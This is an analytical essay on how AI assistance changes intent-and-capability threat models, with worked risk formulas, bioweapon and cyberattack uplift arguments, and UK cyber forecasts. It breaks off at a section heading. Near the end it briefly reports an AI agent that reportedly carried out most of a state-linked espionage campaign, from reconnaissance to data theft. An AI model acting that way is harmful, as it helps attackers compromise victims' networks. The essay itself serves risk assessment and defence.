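# How AI help for attackers changes threat models built on intent and capability

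## How threat assessments combine intent and capability

A threat assessment is a judgement about who might attack something, how, and with what result. Governments use them to decide where to spend money on defence, and companies use them to decide which systems to protect first. AI developers have begun to use them when deciding whether a new model is safe to release. Most assessments start from two properties of the adversary. *Intent* is the adversary's motive and willingness to carry out a given kind of attack. *Capability* is the skill, knowledge, tools, money and time the adversary can bring to it. A *threat model* is a stated account of the adversary, their intent and capability, the target, the method and the expected result.

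AI systems affect capability first. A language model that writes working code, or explains why a laboratory procedure failed, gives its user something that used to require training, a hired specialist or a lot of time. How much danger this adds depends on how capability combines with the rest of the threat model. Security analysts usually assume that capability multiplies the other factors.

### Why analysts multiply

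The case for multiplying intent by capability is that the threat score is zero when either is zero. A friendly neighbour's navy could sink a country's ferries, but nobody plans against it because the neighbour has no wish to do so. A teenager who wants to black out a national power grid but has no idea how to begin is not a danger to the grid either. Adding the two scores would rank the navy high on the strength of its ships alone.

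The equation appears to go back to J. David Singer's 1958 paper on threat perception and disarmament. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, describes tracing it there after meeting "threat = capability × intent" as accepted wisdom during her work as a defence analyst. Singer's own version was longer:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer was writing about the Cold War. If either intent or capability fell to zero, so would the perceived threat, and he proposed reducing capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. That never happened, and as Greenhough points out, the Soviet threat disappeared because the intent did when the Soviet Union fell.

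Later users of Singer's equation kept the multiplication sign but dropped the words "perception" and "estimated". Those words matter, especially for intent, because one government has to guess at another's. The equation also has no units, so there is no agreed meaning for an intent of 0.7 or for doubling it. It correctly implies that there is no threat if either term is zero, and that increasing one term increases the threat if the other is present. But nobody can use it to calculate how much the threat grows when capability rises by half unless the terms are quantities that could in principle be measured.

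### From threat to risk

US homeland security supplied a reason to measure them. In fiscal year 2004 the Department of Homeland Security gave $675 million to 50 urban areas that it thought most exposed to terrorism. Its formula reportedly gave population, infrastructure and threat information weights of nine, six and three, and critics complained that the money did not follow the risk. Willis, Morral and colleagues at RAND (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, argued that the two sides had no shared definition of risk to disagree about. They proposed one for the department to adopt:

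Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Each term has an exact meaning. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specific period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack, once launched, does damage. Consequence is the average amount of damage when it does. With the vertical bar read as "given that", the formula becomes:

Risk = P(attack) × P(damage | attack) × E(damage | damaging attack)

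One of the RAND monograph's examples is a radiological attack on a city's football stadium. With invented figures of a 1% yearly chance of an attack, a 30% chance that an attack injures anyone, and an average of 200 injuries per successful attack, the risk is 0.01 × 0.3 × 200 = 0.6 injuries a year. Under these definitions, the multiplication follows from the rules of probability and is no longer an assumption about how danger works. The product is the expected damage per year.

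Intent and capability are both part of the first term. Willis and colleagues write that "neither intentions without capabilities nor capabilities without intentions pose a threat." Singer multiplies the two, but Willis and colleagues require only that both be present in the same person or organisation. The analyst then estimates a single probability of attack that reflects both.

Capability affects vulnerability as well as threat. The monograph compares a car bomb at an ordinary hotel with one at a fortified military base, where the attacker is less likely to do serious damage. That difference comes from the target, but a better bomber would be more likely to do damage at either. An AI tool that improves attackers can therefore raise both the threat term, because more people are able to attempt attacks, and the vulnerability term, because more attempts succeed.

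Willis and colleagues regarded threat as probably the most uncertain of the three terms. Engineers can test a wall or model a chemical release, but estimates of what terrorists want and can do come from intelligence, history and expert opinion, and the experts often disagree. Defences also change the threat, because attackers kept out of New York may go somewhere less protected. This is one of the reasons the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox gives for rejecting the formula. The formula also produces an expected value, which can be the same for a small loss every year and an enormous loss once a century, though few people would treat these as the same risk.

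### Quantities that can be counted

Radiological attacks on stadiums are so rare that a yearly probability is the natural measure. Cyberattacks are common enough to count. For these, the threat term can give way to a number of attacks, which is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

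*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models cyberattacks using the same four factors. The first two replace threat, the chance of success replaces vulnerability, and damage per success replaces consequence. Intent and capability are spread unevenly across the four factors.

| Factor | What intent contributes | What capability contributes |
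|---|---|---|
| Attackers | How many people want to do this | How many of them are able to start |
| Attempts per attacker per year | Persistence, appetite for risk | Time, money, speed of work |
| Chance of success | Little, beyond the choice of victim | Skill and tools, set against the victim's defences |
| Damage per success | Whether the aim is money, secrets or destruction | Which victims are within reach, and how far the attacker gets |

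Chance of success depends almost entirely on capability, while the other three factors mix capability and intent. To isolate intent, an analyst has to split the number of attackers into the number of willing people and the share of them who are able.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That gives 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and an expected loss of $20 million a year.

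| Case | Groups | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| One factor doubles | 100 | 10 | 4% | $1 million | $40 million |
| All four rise by 25% | 125 | 12.5 | 2.5% | $1.25 million | about $49 million |

A 25% rise in a single factor adds $5 million, so adding four such rises separately would bring the total to $40 million. The total in the last row is about $9 million higher because the increases overlap. The extra groups also make the extra attempts, and those attempts succeed more often and cost more. This is *compounding*, a rise in total risk larger than the rise in any one factor, because several factors that multiply each other rise together.

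The table shows a doubling in the chance of success, but doubling any other factor would give the same $40 million. For defenders, though, twice as many groups would mean 2,000 attempts to detect and block, whereas a doubled chance of success would mean the usual 1,000 attempts but defences that fail twice as often. The chance of success can also grow at most fiftyfold, from 2% to 100%, while the number of attempts has no such limit in theory.

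All four figures are averages, and a product of averages can be inaccurate when the groups differ. Suppose another 100 groups join, but they are beginners who succeed only 1% of the time. The number of attackers doubles, but the loss rises to $30 million instead of doubling to $40 million. If the groups that try most often are also the most skilled, the simple product underestimates the loss.

### Uplift and baseline risk

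*Uplift* is the gain in an attacker's performance from using AI, compared with the same attacker using other available tools. Someone who gets information from a chatbot that they could have found with a search engine in five minutes has received help but almost no uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures a determined user's advantage over what they could do with search engines, openly available documents and ordinary software. One AI company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its danger thresholds at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The company proposes to measure this with controlled trials in which one group has the model and the other does not, but it does not specify how much uplift counts as material.

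*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A trial can find zero uplift, or negative uplift if the model misleads people.

Uplift also varies with who receives it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors in biology gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and are still limited by their own expertise and by physical laboratory work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to put information to use. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced facilities. For example, an amateur whose chance of success rises from 2% to 4% has doubled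 it, but gained only two percentage points. A professional who goes from 40% to 50% has improved by only a quarter, but gained ten points. Over a hundred attempts each, that means ten more victims for the professional and two more for the amateur.

To work out how much a gain in one person's performance adds to risk, an analyst needs a *baseline risk*, the risk that would exist if attackers had no useful AI help. The marginal risk is the risk with AI minus this baseline. For their baseline, Murray and colleagues imagine a world in which any AI that attackers have could not solve even the easiest task in the study's benchmarks, and they fill in the four factors from historical data and expert review. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, treats the baseline the same way for AI risks in general. Much of Murray and colleagues' baseline data comes from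 the years before attackers took up AI widely. As that period recedes, such records become harder to find, and every later baseline has to be partly reconstructed.

Murray and colleagues also divide uplift by where it acts:

- *Efficacy uplift* is a gain in the chance that an attack succeeds.
- *Volume uplift* is a gain in the number of attacks, whether from more attackers or from more attempts by each.
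- *Target uplift* is a gain in how valuable or well defended a victim an attacker can reach.

Target uplift complicates the estimate because it usually moves two factors in opposite directions. If the groups in the example switch from small firms to large ones, damage per success might rise from $1 million to $5 million while the chance of success falls from 2% to 1%. The yearly loss would still rise from $20 million to $50 million. Someone tracking only success rates would conclude that the attackers had become less capable.

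### Rating attackers and describing attacks

Threat models in cybersecurity need a way to state how capable an attacker is. Many recent ones use the *operational capacity levels*, OC1 to OC5, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions, which give a rough upper limit for each level.

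| Level | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic work by professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state-level institutions | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million |
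| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money and skill than the syndicates that share their level, but they are already through the door.

The scale rates individual operations rather than the organisations that run them. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and reserve OC5 for a handful of top priorities. The steps between levels are also uneven, with the budget limit rising tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. Saying that AI lifts an attacker "by one level" can therefore describe very different gains.

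OC levels describe resources, but assessments that use them can also include intent. Nevo and colleagues asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method of theft was for operations at each level. The rating covered whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. Each rating applied to a single operation, and Nevo and colleagues note that many attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. In the earlier example, a group with a 2% chance per attempt has about an 18% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries.

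Analysts commonly describe the attack itself using *MITRE ATT&CK*, a public catalogue of cyberattack tactics and techniques maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. A tactic is a short-term goal during an attack, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and a technique is a means of reaching it (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). MITRE began the catalogue to test whether its own defenders could detect known attacker behaviour, and released it in 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The version for company networks had 227 techniques under 15 tactics by October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), and the latest release added techniques that involve AI. The catalogue draws on observed attacks but doesn't include the probability that a technique will work, so modellers have to find those figures elsewhere.

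### Three senses of compounding

People who argue that AI compounds risk can mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Compounding, in the sense already described, happens across factors. When the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success all rise, the total loss rises faster than any one of them. Compounding therefore requires AI to raise several factors at once. If AI doubles only the chance of success, the loss doubles too, without compounding.

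Compounding can also happen across the steps of one attack. An *attack chain* is the sequence of steps that must all succeed for an attack to reach its goal, and the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps worked. If each of five steps has a 46% chance, the attack has about a 2% chance overall. If the chance at each step rises by a quarter, to 57.5%, the overall chance roughly triples, to about 6%.

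Another chain with the same 2% chance of success can respond very differently to the same AI tool. Suppose four steps succeed 80% of the time and the fifth only 5%. Even if AI made the four easy steps certain, the attack would succeed no more than 5% of the time. If AI does not improve the fifth step, that step is a *bottleneck*, a step or resource that limits the whole attack. If AI raises its success rate from 5% to 10%, the whole attack's chance of success doubles. For this reason, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends that researchers focus their measurements on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could raise the number of successful attacks relatively quickly.

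The remaining sense concerns a population. Suppose 10,000 groups are willing to carry out some attack and only 1% of them have the skill, which gives the 100 groups of the example. If AI lowers the skill required, the number of new attackers depends on how many willing groups were just below the old threshold. If there were many, a small drop could double or triple the number of attackers without any change in motives. If most groups that wanted to attack and were nearly able to had already learned how, the same drop would add few. Multiplying average intent by average capability cannot distinguish these cases, because the number of attackers depends on how often the two occur in the same groups.

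The three effects can reinforce one another, though any of them may fail to occur. Gains at single steps raise the chance of success, and newly able people raise the number of attackers. The loss formula multiplies these two quantities together. If AI doubles a typical attacker's chance of success, the yearly loss may therefore double, but it may also rise by more because new attackers arrive and everyone tries more often, or by less because something other than skill was holding attackers back. If people start to want to attack because they find they can, it is unclear whether intent can still be treated as a separate factor in the formula.

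## The view that AI multiplies risk by giving ability to people with motive

One reason to expect risk to rise much faster than capability is that some people would commit mass murder if they knew how. Very few of them know how today. If AI systems teach them, the number of dangerous people could jump even if nobody's motives change. People who make this argument usually write "motive" and "ability" instead of "intent" and "capability", and most of them are thinking of biological weapons.

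### Joy and Amodei

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made this case in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), long before useful AI assistants existed. In the twentieth century, building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale facilities. Joy expected the genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics of the twenty-first century to need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

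Joy's example was Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy said. Kaczynski had the intent and plenty of general ability, but he had not trained in biology. That training matters because an organism, unlike a bomb, copies itself, so the damage from one successful attack no longer depends on how much the attacker can build.

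In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Joy's warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* and applied it to AI. He had been warning about AI and bioweapons for years (Fortune, 2026). He starts from much the same premise as Singer's equation, that "causing large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability". As long as only a few highly trained people have the ability, a disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague.

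Amodei adds that "ability and motive may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person has little reason to kill strangers at great personal risk. He accepts that there are exceptions. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent because, Amodei argues, even they could not make or obtain one.

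He expects AI to "break the correlation between ability and motive" because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people." He has in mind a long conversation, more like technical support than a search result, in which a model guides an average person through a difficult process over weeks or months and works out what went wrong when a step fails.

Studies of terrorists seem to contradict the negative correlation between ability and motive, because many terrorists are relatively well educated. Amodei replies that this is a selection effect. If only chemists can make a certain bomb, every successful bomber will be a chemist, even if chemists are less violent than other people. He predicts that once the skill barrier falls, less able people who want to kill will begin to attempt such attacks, as they already attempt crimes that take little skill. His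 reply is sound, but it only answers the objection and is not evidence that the correlation exists.

### The same argument in biosecurity

Other writers reached the same conclusion separately or earlier. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observes that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that the overlap with people who would want to "is even smaller". An AI model that could stand in for a human expert would give everyone with access to it an expert adviser. Karnofsky worries about people with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep experience in the field. *Dark Speculation* (2025) restates this in terms of two groups, people with the skills and people with the motive, which barely overlap until AI lets the second group acquire the skills.

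In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Their motives could include ideology, revenge, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment would deter them. This hardly matters at present, because almost none of them have the means to destroy civilisation. The danger comes when so many people have the means that some members of this group are among them.

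Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the US Congress that, as far as anyone knew, no actor then had access to a credible pandemic-class weapon, but that thousands were likely to gain access in the near future (Esvelt, 2021). In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could already follow the simplest published methods for assembling a virus. The estimate starts from the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates awarded in the United States over 20 years. At least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields had the same skills, which brings the US total to about 10,000. The United States trains about a third of such scientists, so the worldwide total is about 30,000.

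In Esvelt's account, these people lacked knowledge of a virus that would cause a new pandemic, so the absence of such an attack so far is weak evidence that skilled people are harmless. His paper also sorts possible attackers by what they want. He counts fewer than 15 powerful nations and fewer than 10 rogue states, all with reasons to hold back. He also counts more than 1,000 "extremists", who want a weapon to coerce others and are somewhat deterrable, and more than 1,000 "zealots", who want to use one and cannot be deterred. Most zealots cannot do original research, though a few may have the skills or set out to acquire them.

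The 30,000 people in Esvelt's estimate owe their capability to published science and cheaper equipment rather than AI. He estimates that an advance made in a leading laboratory takes about five years to come within reach of undergraduates, and 12 or 13 to reach high-school students. AI would speed up the spread of skills that were already spreading, so the baseline for measuring its effect should include people who would have become capable without it.

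AI companies have written this view into their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all current thresholds for biological risk focus on whether a model can bridge the gap between people with limited scientific training and specialists. Not everyone in the field accepts the forecast that amateurs will gain dangerous abilities. From 2003 onwards, biosecurity writers predicted that amateurs with home laboratories would soon have dangerous skills, and in 2014 *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* classed the resulting fear of bioterrorism as a "myth".

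### How many people are both able and willing

Invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Take a population of 10 million. Suppose 1 person in 100,000 is able to carry out some attack, which makes 100 people, and 1 in a million is willing, which makes 10. The expected number who are both is:

People × share who are able × share of the able who are willing

If the two traits are independent, able people are as likely as anyone else to be willing. The expected number of people who are both is then 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0001, so a population of this size has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing such a person. Now suppose AI makes 1 person in 100 able. The population still has only 10 willing people, but the expected number who are both rises a thousandfold, to 0.1. In a world of 8 billion people, the same shares give an expected 0.08 such people before AI and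 80 after.

A negative correlation between ability and willingness makes the increase larger. Suppose the original 100 experts are only a tenth as likely to be willing as everyone else, for the reasons Amodei gives. The starting figure then drops to 0.00001. The people AI makes able are ordinary members of the public, willing at the ordinary rate, so the final figure is still about 0.1, a ten-thousandfold increase.

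That larger ratio comes entirely from a lower starting point. The population ends up with 0.1 dangerous people in either case, and estimates of future harm should use that number rather than the ratio. The number depends on how willing the people who gain the ability are to use it for harm, which nobody has measured.

| Case | Able people | Share of them willing | Able and willing |
|---|---|---|---|
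| Before AI, traits independent | 100 | 1 in a million | 0.0001 |
| Before AI, experts a tenth as willing | 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| After AI, newly able people as willing as average | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 |
| After AI, newly able people a tenth as willing | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 |
| After AI, all 10 willing people get help | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

The last row is the worst case, and it is plausible. Once anybody can rent capability, people get it because they have a use for it, so those willing to use a weapon would be over-represented among those asking for help with one. AI companies' safeguards are meant to deny help to these same people, which counteracts the effect. Amodei's first line of defence is to make models refuse such requests and to run separate classifiers that block dangerous answers. In this example, these measures would work by keeping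 the figure closer to 0.01 than to 10.

Even before AI, people with a motive to attack could seek out the ability, which is a problem for the claim that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist, joined Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and started its biological weapons programme in 1990. Esvelt thinks a present-day Kaczynski would probably train in virology. Careers and prospects may deter most experts from doing harm, but a few dangerous people are determined enough to become experts.

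A crude check doesn't support the negative correlation. Two trained scientists, Endo and apparently Ivins, turned to biological attack. Dividing two by Esvelt's 30,000 gives 1 in 15,000, far above the one in a million that Bostrom supposes for the general public. The comparison is very rough, because the two men belonged to different decades and a different pool of scientists, and Bostrom's figure is for people who would destroy civilisation, which Ivins's attacks could never have done. Still, the argument needs only a large group of willing people who lack the skill, so it doesn't depend on the correlation being negative.

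### From people to yearly risk

A count of dangerous people is not yet a risk, because each of them may or may not act in a given year. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turns one into the other. Sotos wanted to explain why astronomers find no sign of alien civilisations, and his answer is that biotechnology may end them. The model has two quantities: E, the number of people or groups with the means to end civilisation, and P, the chance that each of them uses it in a given year. If they act independently and the first use is fatal, then:

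Chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time in years is about 0.7 / (E × P), where E is the number of people able to trigger a catastrophe and P is the chance per year that any one of them does. To estimate E, Sotos counted scientists who had published on genetic techniques, and found about 180,000 names that each appeared on five or more papers. If P were 1 in 100 million, the median survival time would be just under 390 years. With ten times as many able people and the same P, it would be just under 39 years.

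The expected number of attacks therefore rises in proportion to the number of people able to carry them out. Any more-than-proportional effect arises earlier, when AI makes more people able to attack, and depends on how many were just below the old skill threshold.

Sotos also notes that someone who acquires the means specifically to use it has a P of 1, and that a single such person reduces the median survival time to zero, whatever everyone else is like. The average intent of a population is of little use if the risk comes almost entirely from a few people at the extreme.

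### How small gains add up over eight steps

AI can also raise the chance that an attempt succeeds. Amodei describes a model that guides someone through a long process and fixes mistakes along the way. That kind of help would improve the odds at many steps of the attack chain.

Suppose an attack has eight steps and the attacker has a 70% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all eight is 0.7 multiplied by itself eight times, or 5.8%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 80%, the overall chance becomes 16.8%, so a gain of one-seventh per step nearly triples the chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) builds its risk model this way, so help with any one stage raises the overall risk estimate.

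The result assumes that the steps are independent, the attacker gets one try at each, AI helps equally with all of them, and defenders do nothing new. Changing these assumptions one at a time gives quite different answers.

| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.8% | 16.8% | 2.9 |
| AI helps with only four of the eight steps | 5.8% | 9.8% | 1.7 |
| The attacker can try every step twice | 47% | 72% | 1.5 |
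| One underlying skill decides all eight steps together | 70% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Defenders cut one step to 27.5% in response | 5.8% | 5.8% | 1.0 |

The second row is probably closer to real biology than the first. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examined a model trained on proteins against a standard seven-step chain, which begins with the intention to attack. In its subjective assessment, the model could make four of the seven steps easier, but the other three could still be bottlenecks.

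Retries reduce the ratio but increase the danger, because an attacker with two tries at each step gains 25 percentage points from AI, compared with 11 for an attacker with one. Someone working in private for months can probably repeat most steps, while someone breaking into a defended network may get caught on the first failure.

If the same skill determines success at every step, the compounding disappears. A team that gets through one difficult laboratory stage is more likely to get through the next, because both require the same practical experience. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* deals with this by estimating the chance of success at each step separately for each class of attacker, given that the earlier steps succeeded. It also describes an error in the opposite direction, in which the simple product understates the chance of success because the analyst models only one of several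 ways an attacker could complete a step.

In the last row, defenders cancel eight improvements by making a single step much harder. Karnofsky and Amodei both suggest that defenders could do this by controlling who can order synthetic DNA. Neither treats this as a reason to worry less about AI, and Amodei points out that when he wrote, US federal law did not require suppliers to screen their orders.

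Multiplying the thousandfold rise in able people by the threefold rise in success, to get a three-thousandfold rise in risk, may count the same help twice. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies much the same formula to catastrophic terrorism, and raises the question of whether AI-assisted planning increases the rate of attempts or the chance of success. If "able" means having a reasonable chance of finishing the attack, then better odds at each step are what made the newcomers able, and the analyst has already counted them. Multiplying is legitimate if "able" means only able to start, but the analyst then needs a separate success rate for the newcomers, which is likely to be lower than an expert's.

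### Whether the newly able would bother

Amodei raises what he calls "the best objection" to his own argument, which he says he has rarely seen anyone else make. Even if a model could in principle help with an attack, few people may want to use it that way. A biological attack could well infect the attacker. It doesn't fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have, and it is hard to aim at particular victims. It may also take months even with an AI guide, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience.

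Amodei also gives evidence that methods of murder go in and out of fashion. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s as serial killing declined. He attributes the shift to killers copying other killers rather than to any change in technology. If he is right, making a method of killing easier may have little effect on how many people choose it.

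The objection is stronger than he makes it sound. Someone who wanted to cause a plague badly enough could already have spent years training for it, as Kaczynski might have done in Esvelt's version. The people whom AI would newly empower are therefore disproportionately those who lacked the persistence or the aptitude. AI helps with aptitude, but it helps with persistence only by shortening the job, so the people to worry about are those willing to work at mass murder for months but not for years.

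Amodei replies that a shortage of such people is "very flimsy protection to rely on". Motives can change for any reason or none, and attackers have already used language models, though not for biology. Ideological terrorists are often patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were. Progress in biology may make it possible to select victims by ancestry, which would add a new motive. Even if the wish to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once". He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he is concerned about the total risk over millions of people and several years.

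In the population example, impatience and lack of interest would have to rule out about 999 in every 1,000 of the newly able and willing people to cancel the increase altogether. If only 1 in 100 of them has the patience, the expected number after AI falls from 0.1 to 0.001, which is still ten times the starting figure of 0.0001.

Amodei's reply that the motive only has to appear once also requires that the person act, get past the safeguards and succeed. If each of the 80 able and willing people in a world of 8 billion has a 1% chance of making an attempt in any year, and each attempt has a 5.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten years is about 37%. With the pre-AI figure of 0.08 people, it is about 1 in 2,000. If impatience rules out 99 of every 100 newcomers, the ten-year chance drops from 37% to about 0.5%. Amodei's reply therefore shows that a rare motive can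 still create risk, but not that the risk is high. The size of the risk depends on numbers nobody knows and on how bad one success would be. If casualties could potentially reach the millions, as Amodei fears, even a 0.5% chance is a large risk.

The example also helps show when it is worth working to reduce intent. Bostrom argues that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology, and he spreads his uncertainty evenly over three to six powers of ten. Halving the group prevents disaster only if the number required is between half the group's size and its full size. That window covers 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% to 10% of the range.

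Bostrom's conclusion assumes that the capability has already spread widely. If a population is expected to contain 10 people who will attack and succeed, at least one is almost certain, and halving the expected number to 5 barely changes that. If the expected number is 0.1, the chance of at least one is 9.5%, and halving the expected number lowers it to 4.9%. Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes using deradicalisation to reduce the number of people with a motive to attack. On these figures, that would help most before AI has made many people able to attack.

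### Frequent, low-damage crime

The argument that "it only has to materialize once" does not apply to ordinary crime. One more online fraudster adds a few thefts to a very large total. Harm from fraud depends on how many people commit it and how often, so if most people who gain the ability don't make the effort, most of the predicted harm does not occur.

The jump in numbers is also smaller, because the skill was already less scarce. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 is willing to commit online fraud and 1 in 10 is able. A population of 10 million then has 10,000 willing people and, if the traits are independent, 1,000 who are also able. If AI makes half the population able, that number rises fivefold to 5,000. It could rise at most tenfold, since every willing person would then be able. If only a fifth of the 4,000 newcomers commit fraud, the number of fraudsters rises by 80%. In the plague example,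 the increase was a thousandfold, so even if the objection applies to 99% of the newcomers, a tenfold rise remains.

Defenders also have time to learn from crimes that happen often. Karnofsky leaves fraud off his list of the gravest AI risks partly for this reason. Early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, including detection by the same kind of AI, before losses became very large. Defenders would learn from a first pandemic attack too, but only after it had done its damage.

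Frequent attacks can still fit the argument if each one is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single person could destroy civilisation, but he expects that among billions of people, hundreds would each destroy a city. His condition is that a technology makes moderate harm extremely easy to cause or extreme harm moderately easy to cause, and a destroyed city counts as moderate harm.

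Most cybercrime falls far below that level, but there are exceptions. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, malware released in 2017, caused $10 billion in damage, and notes that many years pass without an attack of that size. One capable and willing group is enough to carry out such an attack, so Amodei's reply applies. Amodei gives cyberattacks less space than biology, even though AI-led ones have already happened, because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

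## The view that AI brings more of the same attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to change cyberattacks much less than Amodei fears it will change biological ones. It forecasts that existing attackers will keep the same motives and much the same methods, but will attack faster, more cheaply and more often. Risk would then rise roughly in line with the number of attacks.

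The agency has published three such forecasts, in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026. Enough time has passed to check the first and part of the second.

### What the probability words mean

NCSC analysts use certain phrases for fixed ranges of probability, taken from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts share.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
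| Likely | 55–75% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Remote chance | 5% or less |

An event that an NCSC forecast calls "unlikely" still has roughly a three in ten chance of happening, though in everyday speech people often use the word for things they mean to ignore. The phrases also express how confident the NCSC is in a forecast, not how large a change it expects. In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks over two years, a forecast that would be correct whether the increase was 5% or fivefold.

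### January 2024: more convincing deception

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) divides attackers into three groups and estimates how much AI would help each with five parts of an attack. These parts include social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information; lateral movement, which means getting from the first compromised computer to others on the same network; and exfiltration, which means copying data out.

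| Attackers | Intent | Reconnaissance | Social engineering and passwords | Malware and other tools | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | High | Moderate | Uplift | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Uplift |
| Capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | High | Moderate | Uplift | Minimal | Minimal | Uplift |
| Less-skilled hackers for hire, petty criminals, activists | Opportunistic | Uplift | Significant (low base) | Moderate (low base) | None | Uplift |

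The grades, from lowest to highest, are minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant, so "uplift" alone means more than "moderate". The NCSC gave no figures for them. It listed each group's intent as background and forecast changes only in capability.

In the novices' row, AI would help most with getting into a system and not at all with moving through the network afterwards. The NCSC therefore expected novices to compromise more devices and accounts, which is less harmful than taking over whole networks. But it also expected each successful attack to do more damage, because AI would help thieves pick out the valuable files in what they had stolen.

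Most of this forecast held up. Later in 2024, the NCSC stated in *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. This is weak evidence, because the NCSC was confirming its own forecast and gave no count. The low ratings for lateral movement look less accurate. In November 2025, within the two-year window, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, probably by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the work from reconnaissance to exfiltration, a range that includes lateral movement. However, the NCSC had assumed that AI would not make a major breakthrough, and had warned that one could change how attackers develop malware and exploit unknown flaws.

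### May 2025: finding flaws in software

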